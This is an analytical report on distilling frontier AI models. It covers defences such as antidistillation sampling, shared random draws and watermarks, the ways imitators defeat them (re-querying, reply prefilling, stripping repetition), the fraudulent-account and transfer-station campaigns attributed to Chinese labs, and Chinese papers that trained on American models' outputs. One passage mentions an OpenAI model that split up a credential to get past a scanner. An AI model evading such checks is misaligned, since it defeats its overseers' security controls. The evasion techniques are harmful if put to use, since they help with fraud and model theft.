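In 2025 Savani and colleagues proposed antidistillation sampling, a defence that works while the model is writing. The provider uses a small stand-in student to estimate which tokens would harm that student if it trained on them. At each step, the provider makes its own model, the teacher, more likely to choose those tokens from among the acceptable ones. Allouah and colleagues describe the contest between such a provider and an imitator. If *v* is how much training on a given answer would help a student, the provider's best response is to multiply the probability of each answer by e^(−λ*v*), where λ is the strength of the defence. The imitator's best response is to multiply the weight of each answer in training by e^(η*v*), where η measures how selective the imitator is.

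The imitator thus undoes what the provider did. Suppose two answers are equally likely, one with value 1 and the other with value 0. With λ = 1, the useful answer makes up 27% of what the provider releases. An imitator that knows the values and sets η = 1 restores it to 50% of the training weight. In practice the imitator can only estimate the values, and it can't give weight to answers it never received.

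Allouah and colleagues tested this with an adaptive imitator that estimated each trace's value from its effect on a separate set of problems. The imitator sent no extra queries, so the results are a lower bound on what a determined imitator could learn. They also tested their own defence, Product-of-Experts, which needs less compute. It blends the teacher's probabilities with those of a small model, which suppresses whatever only the teacher has learned.

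| Test | Defence | Teacher | Student, ordinary imitator | Student, adaptive imitator | Generation time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | None | 87% | 57% | 57% | 1× |
| GSM8K | Antidistillation sampling | 82% | 34% | 52% | 2.9× |
| GSM8K | Product-of-Experts | 82% | 39% | 49% | 1.6× |
| MATH | None | 62% | 15% | 15% | 1× |
| MATH | Antidistillation sampling | 61% | 9% | 13% | 3.9× |
| MATH | Product-of-Experts | 60% | 9% | 13% | 2.3× |

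On GSM8K, antidistillation sampling lowered the accuracy of the ordinary imitator's student by 23 points, but that of the adaptive imitator's student by only 5. It also lowered the accuracy of the provider's own model by 5 points and nearly tripled the time needed to generate each answer. Some of the text became hard to read. One solution, about seats on an aeroplane, kept breaking off to repeat the word "raid". An automated judge, which agreed fairly well with a human rater, rated the reasoning from Product-of-Experts as much easier to check.

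These defences depend on how well the stand-in student resembles the real one, which the provider never sees. They are also sensitive to the choice of stand-in. When Allouah and colleagues replaced the 3-billion-parameter stand-in with a 1.5-billion-parameter model from the same family, antidistillation sampling at the old strength cut the teacher's accuracy to 21%, and they had to retune it.

A provider can instead train the teacher model itself to resist imitation. In *Distillation Traps and Guards*, Zhan, Jing and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned teachers with a reward for differing from a stand-in student. They report that the teachers kept their performance while students trained on them collapsed. This avoids running a second model for every answer, but the provider still has to guess what the imitator's model is like.

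### What a second query buys

Most tests of these defences assume that an imitator sends each prompt once. Libon and colleagues argue that a test should state separately how many prompts the imitator has, what its query budget is, and what the interface allows. Good prompts are hard to produce, but repeating one takes only another query. Libon and colleagues reused the 5,231 GSM8K problems and the teacher and student models from the original evaluation of antidistillation sampling, and changed only what the imitator did.

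The weakest imitator that Libon and colleagues tested sent each problem once and then deleted the repetitive passages from the answers. This recovered much of the lost accuracy without extra queries or knowledge of the defence. Allouah and colleagues had gained less than 3 points from a similar step, probably because they discarded every trace that contained a long repetition instead of removing only the repetition.

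The next imitator could send twice as many queries as it had problems, and it asked again when an answer was wrong. At the three weakest of the defence's five settings, its student did almost as well as with no defence. So the same defence could appear to cut a student's accuracy by 40% or by a few percent, depending on how many queries the imitator could send.

Imitation also worked better through APIs that let the customer write the first words of the model's reply. By starting every reply with the word "First", the imitator gained about 5 more points, and with enough queries its student recovered almost fully at all five settings. Anthropic removed this feature starting with Claude Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6, but DeepSeek still offers it.

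Limiting repeat queries would also restrict honest customers, who need them too. If a defended model answers correctly 70% of the time and each attempt is independent, a customer needs 1/0.7, or about 1.4, queries on average to get a correct answer. Hard problems take many more. Libon and colleagues gave the imitator only as many queries as an honest customer would need, and at the stronger settings this was enough for a nearly full recovery. The imitator can also choose problems whose answers it already knows, so it can tell which replies to discard, while a customer with a new problem may accept a wrong answer.

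### Giving every account the same luck

Large-scale imitators spread their queries over many accounts so that no single account looks suspicious. *Lossless Anti-Distillation Sampling* (Diao, Gai and colleagues, 2026) describes a method meant to make the extra accounts worthless. A model's reply depends partly on random draws. The provider sorts questions by topic, then uses one set of random draws for every account's first question on a topic, another set for every account's second question on it, and so on. An imitator with a hundred accounts therefore gets many near-copies of the same replies. A user with one account notices no difference, because each reply has its usual probability and is independent of that account's other replies.

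Suppose an imitator has *K* accounts and sends *T* queries from each. With ordinary sampling, the gap between the student model's performance on its training data and on new data shrinks roughly in proportion to 1/√(*KT*). If the defender gives every account identical replies, the gap shrinks only as 1/√*T*. With 100 accounts of 1,000 queries each, the imitator then pays for 100,000 replies but learns only as much as from 1,000, and the gap is ten times as large as with ordinary sampling. When the questions cover *N* topics, the rate becomes 1/√(*NT*), so the defence weakens as the imitator asks about more topics.

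The teacher in the experiments was a Qwen model with 397 billion parameters. The provider's sorting was imperfect, so similar questions shared their random draws only 70% of the time.

| Student and test | Gain with ordinary sampling | Gain with shared draws |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, GSM8K | 29.8 points | 19.1 points |
| Llama-3.1-8B, MATH | 14.6 | 8.9 |
| DeepSeek-Math-7B, GSM8K | 49.5 | 36.4 |
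| DeepSeek-Math-7B, MATH | 26.5 | 21.4 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, HumanEval (programming) | 15.3 | 8.5 |

The defence removed between about a fifth and just under half of the gain without reducing accuracy for ordinary users. It is also the only one of these defences with a clear effect on programming. But the set-up favoured the defence, because the imitator asked every question in ten different wordings and the method penalises that kind of repetition. A copier who asked ten different questions would probably lose less. Diao and colleagues also concede that an imitator who worked out how the provider sorts questions could send all the similar ones from a single account. They tested the effect of sorting errors but did not test an imitator who adapts to the defence.

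### Marking the answers

A watermark may let a developer prove later that its model was copied, though it doesn't prevent the copying. The developer uses a secret key to guide the model's random word choices. The text reads normally, but someone with the key can detect a pattern. A student model trained on enough of this text inherits a faint version of the pattern. Anthropic has watermarked text from new Claude models since August 2026, according to Chang and colleagues, who work at Meta.

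An older test by Sander and colleagues checks for the pattern by counting the words in the suspect model's output that the key favours. Chang and colleagues feed the suspect's text to a small, clean model and calculate how training on that text would change the model's weights. They subtract the changes that text from any ordinary model would cause and compare the remainder with the changes caused by the teacher's text. They do this for the real key and for 999 decoy keys that the teacher never used to mark its answers. If the suspect wasn't trained on the teacher's answers, the real key is no more likely to match than any decoy, so it ranks first in only one test in a thousand on average.

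Chang and colleagues trained 1,200 student models of 24 types for each version of the watermark and allowed a false alarm rate of 0.1%. Their test detected 79% of the students with the easiest version, compared with 29% for the older test. With the hardest version, in which each word choice depends on more of the preceding text, the rates were 45% and 1.3%. Most of the students their test missed had failed to learn the task, so they had not gained much from copying.

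A real copier could be much harder to catch. When 10% or less of the student's traces carried the watermark, the test did no better than chance. It found more than 90% of students only when the share reached three quarters. A laboratory that mixes one company's answers with other data might therefore escape detection without trying to. The verifier also has to test the skill the student was trained on. For students trained on competition mathematics, questions on general chat revealed almost nothing, and even grade-school mathematics revealed little.

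The watermark remained detectable after further training with reinforcement learning, the usual next step after distillation. Supervised fine-tuning on unmarked reasoning text almost completely hid it from a verifier who could see only the student's answers. An older test with access to the student's weights still found it in most cases, but that test also used the traces the student had trained on, which a real investigator would rarely have.

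Ma and colleagues tried a more conspicuous mark. Their rewriter added a secret association between two phrases to 10% of the traces, and the verifier later asked the student about one phrase to see if it produced the other. With 20 questions, they detected copying by each of three students at least 99% of the time, with false alarms in at most 2% of trials. This method works with far less marked data than the statistical watermark, at least when all the training data come from one teacher. However, honest customers sometimes receive reasoning that contains an irrelevant phrase.

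### What honest users and outside researchers lose

The developer's own safety staff lose little from most of these defences, because they can still read the full reasoning and study the model with the defence switched off. Customers get less accurate answers, wait longer and lose explanations they could check, while outside safety researchers lose evidence.

OpenAI's long-running model split up a credential to get past a scanner, and its reasoning trace recorded that purpose. A summary of the trace might have left this out, and an outside researcher who receives only summaries can't compare them with the originals to find out how often they omit something.

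Three US agencies have advised developers to alter answers as a defence against distillation, but altered answers can also distort safety research. A researcher who receives them while measuring how often a model misbehaves is measuring the model and the defence together, and may unknowingly publish wrong results if the provider doesn't disclose the defence. Safety researchers could easily receive altered answers by mistake, because they send large numbers of systematic requests, as copiers do, and Jiang notes that an API can't distinguish a distillation query from a legitimate one.

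Even the method of Diao and colleagues, which leaves ordinary users no worse off, can mislead an evaluator. Suppose a research group asks a model the same question 200 times from each of 50 accounts, looking for a failure that occurs once in 1,000 replies. With 10,000 independent replies, the group would almost certainly see the failure. If all the accounts share their random draws, it gets only 200 independent replies and has an 18% chance of seeing the failure, so it might report that the model is safe.

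Diao and colleagues recommend that providers offer approved evaluators a separate route without the shared draws. Providers could also give these evaluators full reasoning traces and unaltered answers. The provider would be running a restricted release inside a public one, and would have to decide which outsiders to trust with the information it hides from rivals. Researchers who want to investigate the provider itself would need its permission.

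## Company and government reports of copying campaigns

Real copying campaigns are much harder to study than distillation experiments, in which researchers know the teacher model, count the queries and can test the student model. In a real campaign, the teacher's developer has the traffic logs and the copier has the student's training data, and neither publishes them. Since February 2026, however, American AI companies and then the US government have published summaries of the logs.

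### The first three campaigns

In a detailed report published on February 23, 2026, Anthropic accused three Chinese companies, DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax, of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold more than 16 million exchanges with Claude, or roughly 700 per account.

MiniMax accounted for more than 13 million of these exchanges. It focused on tool use and agentic coding, in which a model completes a many-step programming job by itself. Moonshot, which makes the Kimi models, had more than 3.4 million exchanges, covering coding, data analysis, computer vision and agents that operate a computer. It later tried to extract and reconstruct Claude's reasoning traces.

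DeepSeek accounted for just over 150,000 of the exchanges, less than 1%. It had Claude grade answers against a marking scheme and write censorship-safe alternatives to questions about subjects such as dissidents and party leaders. Anthropic thinks DeepSeek wanted to use these alternatives to train its own models to steer conversations away from censored topics.

DeepSeek also showed Claude finished answers and asked it to imagine the reasoning behind them and write it out step by step. Anthropic describes this as a way to generate reasoning data in bulk, but the method may not work well. In Lee and colleagues' experiment, a student model trained on reasoning written to justify a known answer became much worse at mathematics. The teacher model in that experiment was no stronger than the student, so Claude's explanations may have been more useful.

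Anthropic says it identified all three companies with high confidence by comparing internet addresses, the technical data attached to requests, and the infrastructure behind the accounts. In some cases, other companies had seen the same actors on their own services. DeepSeek's accounts shared payment methods and sent synchronised traffic, and Anthropic traced the request data to specific researchers. Moonshot's request data matched the public profiles of senior staff. MiniMax's traffic fitted the timing of its public product roadmap. That would be weak evidence alone, but it supported what the request data indicated. If the matches are as Anthropic describes them, the identifications are probably right. Anthropic wrote that it was making the evidence available to everyone with a stake in the outcome, but it published its conclusions without the logs.

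Anthropic detected MiniMax's campaign while it was still running, before MiniMax had released the model it was training. When Anthropic launched a new model during the campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to it within 24 hours. A public launch can therefore start leaking skill almost immediately. The switch also suggests that MiniMax didn't regard the older Claude model, or anything else on sale, as a perfect substitute for the new one. If so, some of what it copied was leakage in the sense of section 1. But switching models is easy for a copier, so the speed of the move is weak evidence of how much better the new model was.

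The fraudulent users most often got in through educational accounts, security research programmes and start-up programmes. Anthropic has since tightened its checks on all three. A developer that limited a model to vetted users would probably admit many of those users through similar programmes, so a restricted release would leak much less only if the vetting were much stricter than Anthropic's was at the time.

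### How transfer stations work

Many of these accounts come from a market that exists mainly to sell American AI to people in China. *America Won't Beat the Distillation Ecosystem* (Uren, 2026) describes this market, drawing on a profile by Zilan Qian for the newsletter ChinaTalk. Some suppliers register accounts in bulk. Others provide foreign phone numbers to receive verification codes, or let customers pay through Chinese payment systems. If an AI company asks for identification, the suppliers forge it. If that fails, agents travel to low-income countries and recruit real people to complete the check in person.

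The transfer station forwards each customer's request through one of these accounts and returns the answer. Anthropic found one network that ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once and mixed distillation traffic with other customers' requests. Whenever Anthropic banned an account, a new one replaced it.

Chinese customers pay as much as 70% to 90% less than the official price. According to Uren, the stations can afford this partly because they collect free credits that come with new accounts and divide one expensive subscription among several people. They also sell logs of their customers' requests and the model's replies to Chinese AI developers. Some cheat by charging for a frontier model and sending requests to a cheaper one.

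This makes traffic counts harder to interpret. Most customers of a transfer station, including students, professors, programmers and hobbyists, are not copying anything, and an American company has to separate their requests from those of a laboratory that uses the same accounts. A laboratory that buys logs may never send a request of its own, so a count of its traffic would miss what it bought. The laboratory also can't be sure which model wrote the answers. If the station substituted another model, the laboratory may be training on the output of one it could have downloaded for free.

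Uren doubts that the US government can do much about this market, because ordinary customers pay for it and the logs are a by-product. Even if no laboratory could send requests, the logs would still be for sale.

### Alibaba and the growing counts

In June 2026, Anthropic told US lawmakers that operators affiliated with Alibaba and its AI laboratory, Qwen, had carried out the largest known copying campaign. Uren, citing Anthropic's letter, reports 28.8 million exchanges through more than 25,000 fraudulent accounts between April 22 and June 5. The Hacker News' *Anthropic Says Seven China-Based AI Labs Ran Industrial-Scale Claude Distillation Attacks* (2026) reports that in September Anthropic said it had observed 151 million exchanges by Alibaba-affiliated operators between May and July, aimed at Claude's reasoning.

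The two periods overlap, so the figures can't be added together. The first figure averages 640,000 exchanges a day. If traffic ran at that rate until June 5, the rest of the 151 million would require about 2.3 million a day from then until the end of July. The radio station 93.5 The Lloyd reported a peak of nearly 3 million a day from more than 3,500 accounts, which is compatible with that estimate. So the campaign may have more than tripled in intensity, in which case publicly accusing Alibaba did not stop it. Or Anthropic may have got better at recognising Alibaba's traffic and counted exchanges it had missed in June.

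The September report also describes methods missing from the February one. DeepSeek, Xiaomi and Moonshot fed conversations between their own models and users into Claude and trained on its responses. Other laboratories secretly rerouted their users' requests to Claude and kept the exchanges. These methods also give the laboratories realistic prompts, because real users write them.

Copying campaigns also send information to the company being copied. Some of the conversations contained sensitive material from individuals, multinational companies and, in Anthropic's words, "state-affiliated actors". A Chinese company that copies Claude in this way gives Anthropic, an American company, a view of what the Chinese company's customers are doing. Nobody has published an estimate of how much Anthropic learned from this.

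### What OpenAI and Google reported

Suspicions about DeepSeek are older than Anthropic's disclosures. Just Security's *The Case for Imposing Costs on China’s AI Distillation Campaigns* says that in 2024 security researchers at Microsoft saw people allegedly linked to DeepSeek taking large amounts of data through OpenAI's API. When DeepSeek released its R1 reasoning model in January 2025, David Sacks, then the White House AI adviser, said there was "substantial evidence" that it had learned from OpenAI's models.

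In a February 2026 memo to the House Select Committee on China, OpenAI wrote that DeepSeek employees had developed code to collect the outputs of American models automatically. OpenAI also wrote that they had got around its restrictions by sending requests through third-party routers that hid their source. According to Caixin Global (2026), OpenAI found that most such activity came from China, with occasional traces from Russia. Google's threat researchers reported that similar attempts to extract Gemini's abilities had become more frequent over the previous year.

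In these accounts, three competitors with separate systems describe much the same behaviour, which makes it less likely that Anthropic misread its own logs. But the accounts are not fully independent. Fudan University's *America’s “Adversarial Distillation” Crackdown and the Politics of Global AI Innovation* (2026) cites a Bloomberg report that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google had begun sharing information about distillation through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, by early April. Accounts published after that may repeat one another's conclusions.

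Google's report of September 2026 mostly concerns theft by hackers. Lyngaas, in *US claims Chinese AI firms are carrying out ‘industrial-scale’ theft*, describes it as a warning about attempts to steal weights, source code and computing time. These thefts don't depend on a public release in the way distillation does, so counting them as leakage from deployment would overstate the harm deployment does.

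### The September advisory

The White House took up the companies' complaint in April 2026. Michael Kratsios, its director of science and technology policy, accused actors based mainly in China of "deliberate, industrial-scale campaigns", according to Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets*. He argued that distillation let them release models that appear to match American ones at a fraction of the cost. He predicted that companies building on these "fragile foundations" would struggle to trust their own models as defences improved.

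On September 8, the NSA, CISA and FBI issued a much more detailed joint advisory. The agencies said DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI had extracted "billions of tokens across millions of exchanges/requests" from versions of Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok since at least late 2024. The six companies used transfer stations and the other routes listed in section 1, and their software switched to another route when one closed. They also ran systems that checked whether a provider had tampered with its answers.

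SecureWorld's *U.S. Agencies Call Out China's Industrial-Scale Distillation of Frontier AI Models* (2026) adds that StepFun pooled its employees' accounts and spread sessions among them, and that some companies automatically chose routes by price. The agencies report that MiniMax tried to make Claude Code identify as a MiniMax product. MiniMax also used Claude Code to develop its own software, which may break Anthropic's rules but is distillation only if MiniMax trained on the results.

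The agencies' strongest claim is that distillation is the "critical core" of how these companies develop models, rather than a supplement. They infer this from the campaigns' "sheer scale" and sophistication. The inference is weak because a laboratory that gets answers at a tenth of the official price has little reason to limit how many it collects, and may collect far more than it can use. To support the claim, the agencies would need to know what share of the companies' training data came from American models, or how well the companies' models would have performed without distillation. They write that distillation significantly shortens development and cuts its cost, but their summary gives no figure for either effect.

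They are more cautious about the Chinese government, saying only that it was likely aware. SecureWorld points out that they present no direct evidence even of that.

They advise developers to "subtly alter" the answers they give to suspected copiers, a measure that the experiments in section 5 tested in various forms. SecureWorld lists three kinds of alteration: shallower reasoning, a different but correct line of reasoning, and changes of style. Developers are advised to tell safety researchers and outside evaluators about the alterations, but not the suspected copier, who would then move to another account.

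This exemption protects a researcher only if the developer knows who the researcher is. The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms* objects that an ordinary customer who is wrongly suspected gets worse answers and has no way to know it. The measure may also do little against the companies it targets if, as the agencies say, they already test for tampering. In Libon and colleagues' experiments, an imitator recovered most of what a similar defence had taken away by asking again when an answer was wrong.

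### Teachers that arrived after their students

The advisory lists the American models that each company used as teachers, so readers can check some of its claims against public release dates. The agencies write that DeepSeek distilled twelve models between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train R1 and V3. DeepSeek released V3 in December 2024 and R1 in January 2025, before most of the twelve existed.

DeepSeek later released new versions under both names, including a revised R1 in May 2025, V3.1 in August and V3.2 in the autumn. The table shows the earliest version that each teacher could realistically have helped to train.

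| Teacher in the advisory | Released | Earliest plausible student |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | Original V3 and R1 |
| GPT-4o | May 2024 | Original V3 and R1 |
| Claude 3.7 | February 2025 | Revised R1 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro and Flash previews | Spring 2025 | Revised R1 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | Late May 2025 | V3.1 |
| Grok 4 | July 2025 | V3.1 |
| Claude Opus 4.1, GPT-5 | August 2025 | V3.2 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Late September 2025 | Final V3.2 (December 2025) |

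The remaining two, "GPT-4 Mini" and "GPT-4 Nano", are not OpenAI product names. The agencies probably mean GPT-4.1 mini and GPT-4.1 nano, which OpenAI released in April 2025.

If "R1 and V3" means the two families of models, later versions can therefore explain how all twelve came to be on the list, but not the dates. Opus 4.1, GPT-5 and Sonnet 4.5 came out between August and late September 2025, after any reasonable reading of "mid-2025", and Grok 4 is a borderline case. Either the campaign lasted longer than the agencies state or the list combines several campaigns. The agencies also name Gemini 3 Pro as a teacher for MiniMax's M2 model, but Google released Gemini 3 Pro in November 2025, about three weeks after M2 came out. An updated M2 could explain this.

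These errors matter for probably the best-known question about distillation, whether DeepSeek built the original R1 by copying, though they don't show that the accusations are false. R1 caused alarm because it seemed to rival o1, OpenAI's 2024 reasoning model, at very low cost. According to Interconnects, OpenAI accused DeepSeek of tricking its API into revealing hidden reasoning traces. Yet o1 is not among the twelve teachers the advisory lists. The only two that were certainly available in time, GPT-4 and GPT-4o, don't produce reasoning traces of that kind. Microsoft's observations from 2024 are better evidence about the original R1 than the advisory's list.

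The agencies also say DeepSeek's published training cost of $5.6 million is misleading because it leaves out the cost of the data DeepSeek obtained by distillation. That figure comes from DeepSeek's technical report on the original V3, so the teacher models released in 2025 can't have contributed to the training it covers. The agencies don't estimate the missing cost.

The list for Moonshot also has odd entries. A leading laboratory in 2025 would have learned little from GPT-3, which dates from 2020, and nobody needs a fraudulent account to use GPT-oss-20b, which is an open-weight model. The most serious claim is that Moonshot used a significant amount of data from Claude Fable 5 to train Kimi K3, but Kimi K3's reliance on Fable 5 is disputed.

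### How much text the copiers collected

A count of exchanges means little without some idea of how much training text they contain. In Interconnects, Lambert estimated this for Anthropic's February figures by assuming that each exchange contained between 10,000 and 25,000 tokens. Moonshot and MiniMax together had 16.4 million exchanges, so the range is

16.4 million × 10,000 = 164 billion tokens

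to

16.4 million × 25,000 = 410 billion tokens.

For comparison, Lambert uses the fine-tuning data for Olmo 3, an open model that he helped to build, which came to 20 billion tokens. The same assumption gives these figures for each company:

| Company | Exchanges | Estimated tokens | Multiple of Olmo 3's fine-tuning data |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | 150,000 | 1.5–3.8 billion | 0.1–0.2 |
| Moonshot | 3.4 million | 34–85 billion | 2–4 |
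| MiniMax | 13 million | 130–325 billion | 7–16 |

Lambert concludes that the quantities of data reported for Moonshot and MiniMax could meaningfully improve a model in the later stages of training. A laboratory could reasonably use ten times as much fine-tuning data as Olmo 3 did, so these companies could have used most of their data. Lambert expects the effect for DeepSeek to be negligible. He thinks a small team was probably experimenting and that much of the company didn't know about it. Anthropic nevertheless put DeepSeek first in its account, which Lambert attributes to DeepSeek's fame in the United States.

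DeepSeek's number is a minimum, since it covers only what Anthropic detected on its own service. DeepSeek may have used other American models more heavily, or bought logs. A small amount of well-chosen data can also be valuable, as Muennighoff and colleagues found with competition mathematics. But the February figures do not support treating DeepSeek as the main example of copying from Claude.

The estimate depends heavily on what counts as an exchange, which Anthropic's February account doesn't define. A coding agent's software usually sends the model the whole session so far at every step. If a session has 50 steps and each adds 1,000 tokens, the exchanges grow from 1,000 tokens to 50,000 and average 25,500, close to the top of Lambert's range. But the session contains only 50,000 tokens of distinct text. If all the exchanges were like this, the 410 billion tokens would contain only about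 16 billion tokens of distinct text, slightly less than Olmo 3's fine-tuning data. Lambert's figures would hold if each reply contained at least 10,000 tokens of new text, which is plausible for long reasoning but not for most steps of a coding job.

Under the same assumption, Alibaba's 151 million exchanges would contain 1.5 to 3.8 trillion tokens. Even if 96% of that were repetition, 60 to 150 billion tokens would remain. The case that copiers collected a useful amount of text is therefore stronger for Alibaba than for any company in the February disclosure.

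### From traffic to a better model

A provider can tell from its logs how many requests arrived, what they contained, whether the accounts acted together, and often who was probably behind them. The logs are less reliable evidence of the requests' purpose. In an example from Anthropic, a user instructs Claude to act as an expert data analyst and support its conclusions with complete reasoning. One such prompt is unremarkable, but Anthropic saw variations of it tens of thousands of times across hundreds of coordinated accounts, a pattern that is rare among ordinary customers.

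Heavy use of a coding tool is harder to classify. Suppose 200 engineers at a Chinese company use Claude through a transfer station for their normal work, and each generates 300 exchanges a day. They would produce 13 million exchanges in about seven months, as many as Anthropic attributes to MiniMax. Anthropic's other evidence suggests that MiniMax was doing more than ordinary programming, but some of the 13 million may well have been that. Anthropic hasn't said how it separated copying from ordinary programming.

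Logs do not show what a copier did with the answers it collected. It may have discarded most of them, trained a model that it never released, or found that they made its model worse, as answers from some teacher models did in the experiments in section 4. Even for MiniMax, whose campaign Anthropic watched from data collection to the model's launch, Anthropic published no estimate of how much Claude's answers had improved the model.

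Lambert thinks Anthropic is right to be concerned about distillation but doesn't consider it crucial to the Chinese laboratories' capabilities. He also doubts that anyone could easily express its effect as months gained. Lambert trains models himself, and his judgement is about as well supported as the agencies' opposite view; the logs are compatible with both.

### Replies from China

The next day, a spokesperson for China's Ministry of Commerce called the advisory's allegations groundless and without legal basis, according to *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures* (Chen and Li, 2026), an article in the state-run *Global Times*. The spokesperson described distillation as a neutral technique that developers everywhere use, including American ones, and accused Washington of a double standard. The spokesperson also said China would take "resolute countermeasures"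 if the United States used distillation as a pretext to suppress Chinese AI companies. In July, the ministry had claimed that many American companies use Chinese models for distillation.

This reply defends the technique, which the US agencies had already called legitimate, but doesn't address the fake accounts, stolen payment cards or evasion of regional limits. None of the six companies responded to The Next Web's request for comment.

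Fudan University's memo, published in May, points out that nobody called it theft when Stanford's Alpaca and Berkeley's Vicuna, two well-known academic models, were trained on the outputs of OpenAI's models or on conversations with them. The memo also cites Composer 2, a coding model from the American company Cursor. Cursor admitted that it had built Composer 2 on Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 after developers noticed the name of a Kimi model in its API responses.

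Alpaca and Vicuna are good examples of a double standard, at least about training on another company's answers. Composer 2 is a weaker example because Moonshot had published the weights of Kimi K2.5 for others to use. Cursor therefore needed neither false identities nor a transfer station, though it at first left Moonshot's contribution out of its announcement. Composer 2 better shows that American companies also gain from Chinese releases, and a full account of leakage would have to subtract those gains.

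The memo's technical argument is that distillation can't transfer inventions such as DeepSeek's more efficient forms of attention, the mechanism by which a model relates different parts of a text. This is correct, because a model's answers don't reveal its architecture. Chinese laboratories therefore do important work of their own, but copying may still have added substantially to the skill of the finished models.

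Critics in both countries also say that Anthropic is in an awkward position to accuse others of copying. Fortune (2026) reports that in September 2025 the company agreed to pay $1.5 billion, about $3,000 for each of roughly 500,000 works, to settle a lawsuit by authors over books it had allegedly downloaded from pirate libraries. The settlement is relevant to whether Anthropic deserves sympathy, but not to whether the 151 million exchanges took place.

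### The word "attack" and the interests behind it

Anthropic calls these campaigns "distillation attacks". Lambert prefers the term "synthetic data", which covers any training text written by a model. He says that developers everywhere use such data, and that anyone who takes it from a model they don't own is arguably distilling. American companies have long prohibited customers from using their models' answers to build competing products. Academics worried about this restriction in 2022 and 2023, but the worry faded, and no company took action against the smaller developers who ignored it.

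The word "attack" covers two kinds of conduct that are easier to judge separately. Opening accounts with stolen cards and forged documents is fraud, whatever the purpose. Training on a model's answers is at most a breach of contract, unless a court decides that the answers are trade secrets, which Just Security calls a novel question. An American laboratory that openly bought the same answers and trained on them might break the same terms without anyone calling it an attack.

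Anthropic also has a reason to defend limits on the sale of advanced chips to China, since it supports them and the rapid progress of Chinese laboratories looks like evidence that they don't work. In the February disclosure, it argues that this progress depends "in significant part" on what the laboratories extracted from American models, and that the controls are therefore more effective than they seem. The traffic logs provide little support for this argument because they don't measure progress. Anthropic and OpenAI also compete with Chinese companies that charge much less. Fudan University's memo lists DeepSeek's V4-Pro at $3.48 per million output tokens.

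The US government had a negotiation with China to consider. Kratsios' memo appeared a few weeks before President Trump was due in Beijing, and the advisory appeared shortly before Xi Jinping was due in Washington. According to Lyngaas, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent responded to the advisory by threatening sanctions. The agencies had access to information from several companies and perhaps to their own intelligence, but some of their material, such as MiniMax's 24-hour switch, matches what Anthropic had already published.

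Other American companies have opposite interests. Nvidia sells chips to companies that train models, and Meta released an open-weight model in August that it had trained partly by distillation. On July 24, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, published a letter that Meta, Microsoft, Dell and Hugging Face also signed. According to Caixin Global, the signatories asked policymakers not to confuse normal model development with unauthorised data collection, and to deal with unlawful extraction through targeted legal and commercial measures rather than broad restrictions. By Caixin Global's account, they did not dispute that the campaigns had happened.

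A Chinese specialist in intellectual property told Caixin Global that American companies have lobbied instead of suing because neither country's law clearly defines distillation. A lawsuit in an American court would probably have required both sides to hand over records, including the provider's logs and the copier's training data. Anyone trying to work out how much the copier's model had learned would need those records.

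## Chinese papers, state use and traces in the models themselves

Many Chinese researchers have published accounts of how they train models on answers from American models. Reuters' *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026) draws on more than 300 Chinese academic papers, patents, corporate disclosures, recruitment notices and government documents. These describe how researchers use American models to answer questions, write code and solve hard problems, how companies build software to automate the process, and how specialist workers prepare the results as training material for smaller Chinese models. Reuters concludes that this practice, known as distillation, has spread from academic experiments into mainstream industrial use. A former Alibaba engineer told Reuters that distillation is attractive because a team can keep a good answer from one expensive query and reuse it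 for training.

### From o1's answers to a Qwen model

One of Reuters' examples is *O1 Replication Journey* (Huang, Zou and colleagues, 2024), from Shanghai Jiao Tong University. The team selected Olympiad-level mathematics problems with numerical answers. OpenAI's o1 hides its reasoning trace, so they had to prompt it carefully to get long solutions. They kept about 5,000 solutions in which o1 reviewed its own steps, then used GPT-4o mini, a cheaper OpenAI model, to translate them into Chinese. This gave them 10,750 question-and-answer pairs across the two languages, which they used for supervised fine-tuning of Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, an open-weight Alibaba model with 72 billion parameters.

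The training examples were all mathematical, but the team tested the model on other subjects.

| Test | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Planning questions, first set (experts' rating) | 81.6 | 88.0 |
| Planning questions, second set (experts' rating) | 77.2 | 87.2 |
| Chinese questions with a misleading premise | 89.7% | 92.7% |
| Chinese factual questions | 69.1% | 62.7% |
| Safe answers, Flames | 91.0% | 92.5% |
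| Safe answers, WildSafety | 92.0% | 86.5% |

The two largest gains come from three experts' ratings of answers to 100 questions. The new model's answers were more elaborate, and Gudibande and colleagues found in 2023 that raters had overestimated copied models because of their style. On factual questions, the longer reasoning left more room for fabrication, sometimes including made-up searches on a search engine the model didn't have. The drop on WildSafety amounts to 11 more unsafe answers out of 200.

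The paper's best-known result comes from a separate experiment with a Qwen model specialised in mathematics. After training on o1's solutions, it solved 13 of 30 problems from the AIME competition, compared with 12 for o1-preview and 21 for o1-mini. The claim that it "outperforms" o1-preview therefore rests on a single problem. Huang and colleagues give no score for the model before training, so the size of o1's contribution is unknown.

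The paper is better evidence of practice and intent. In a footnote, the researchers cite OpenAI's terms of use and say the distillation was strictly for research and that they won't fully disclose it. They also write that groups trying to replicate o1 commonly distil without saying so, and warn that this shortcut could leave researchers dependent on whoever builds the next teacher model.

### Industrial practice and its limits as evidence

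*DistilQwen2.5* (Wang, Yan and colleagues, 2025), from Alibaba, describes a more automated system. Alibaba's own Qwen-max handled Chinese text, and GPT-4 and GPT-4o handled other languages. These teacher models wrote variations on existing instructions, answered them, rewrote the answers with more reasoning, selected the most useful examples and checked facts. Training on the results raised the smallest Qwen student, with half a billion parameters, from 42.8 to 51.4 on a test of following precise instructions, but raised a student with 7 billion parameters only from 81.5 to 83.4. Stronger students also tended to gain less in the experiments in section 4. Because the system used American and Chinese teachers together, these scores do not isolate how much the American ones added.

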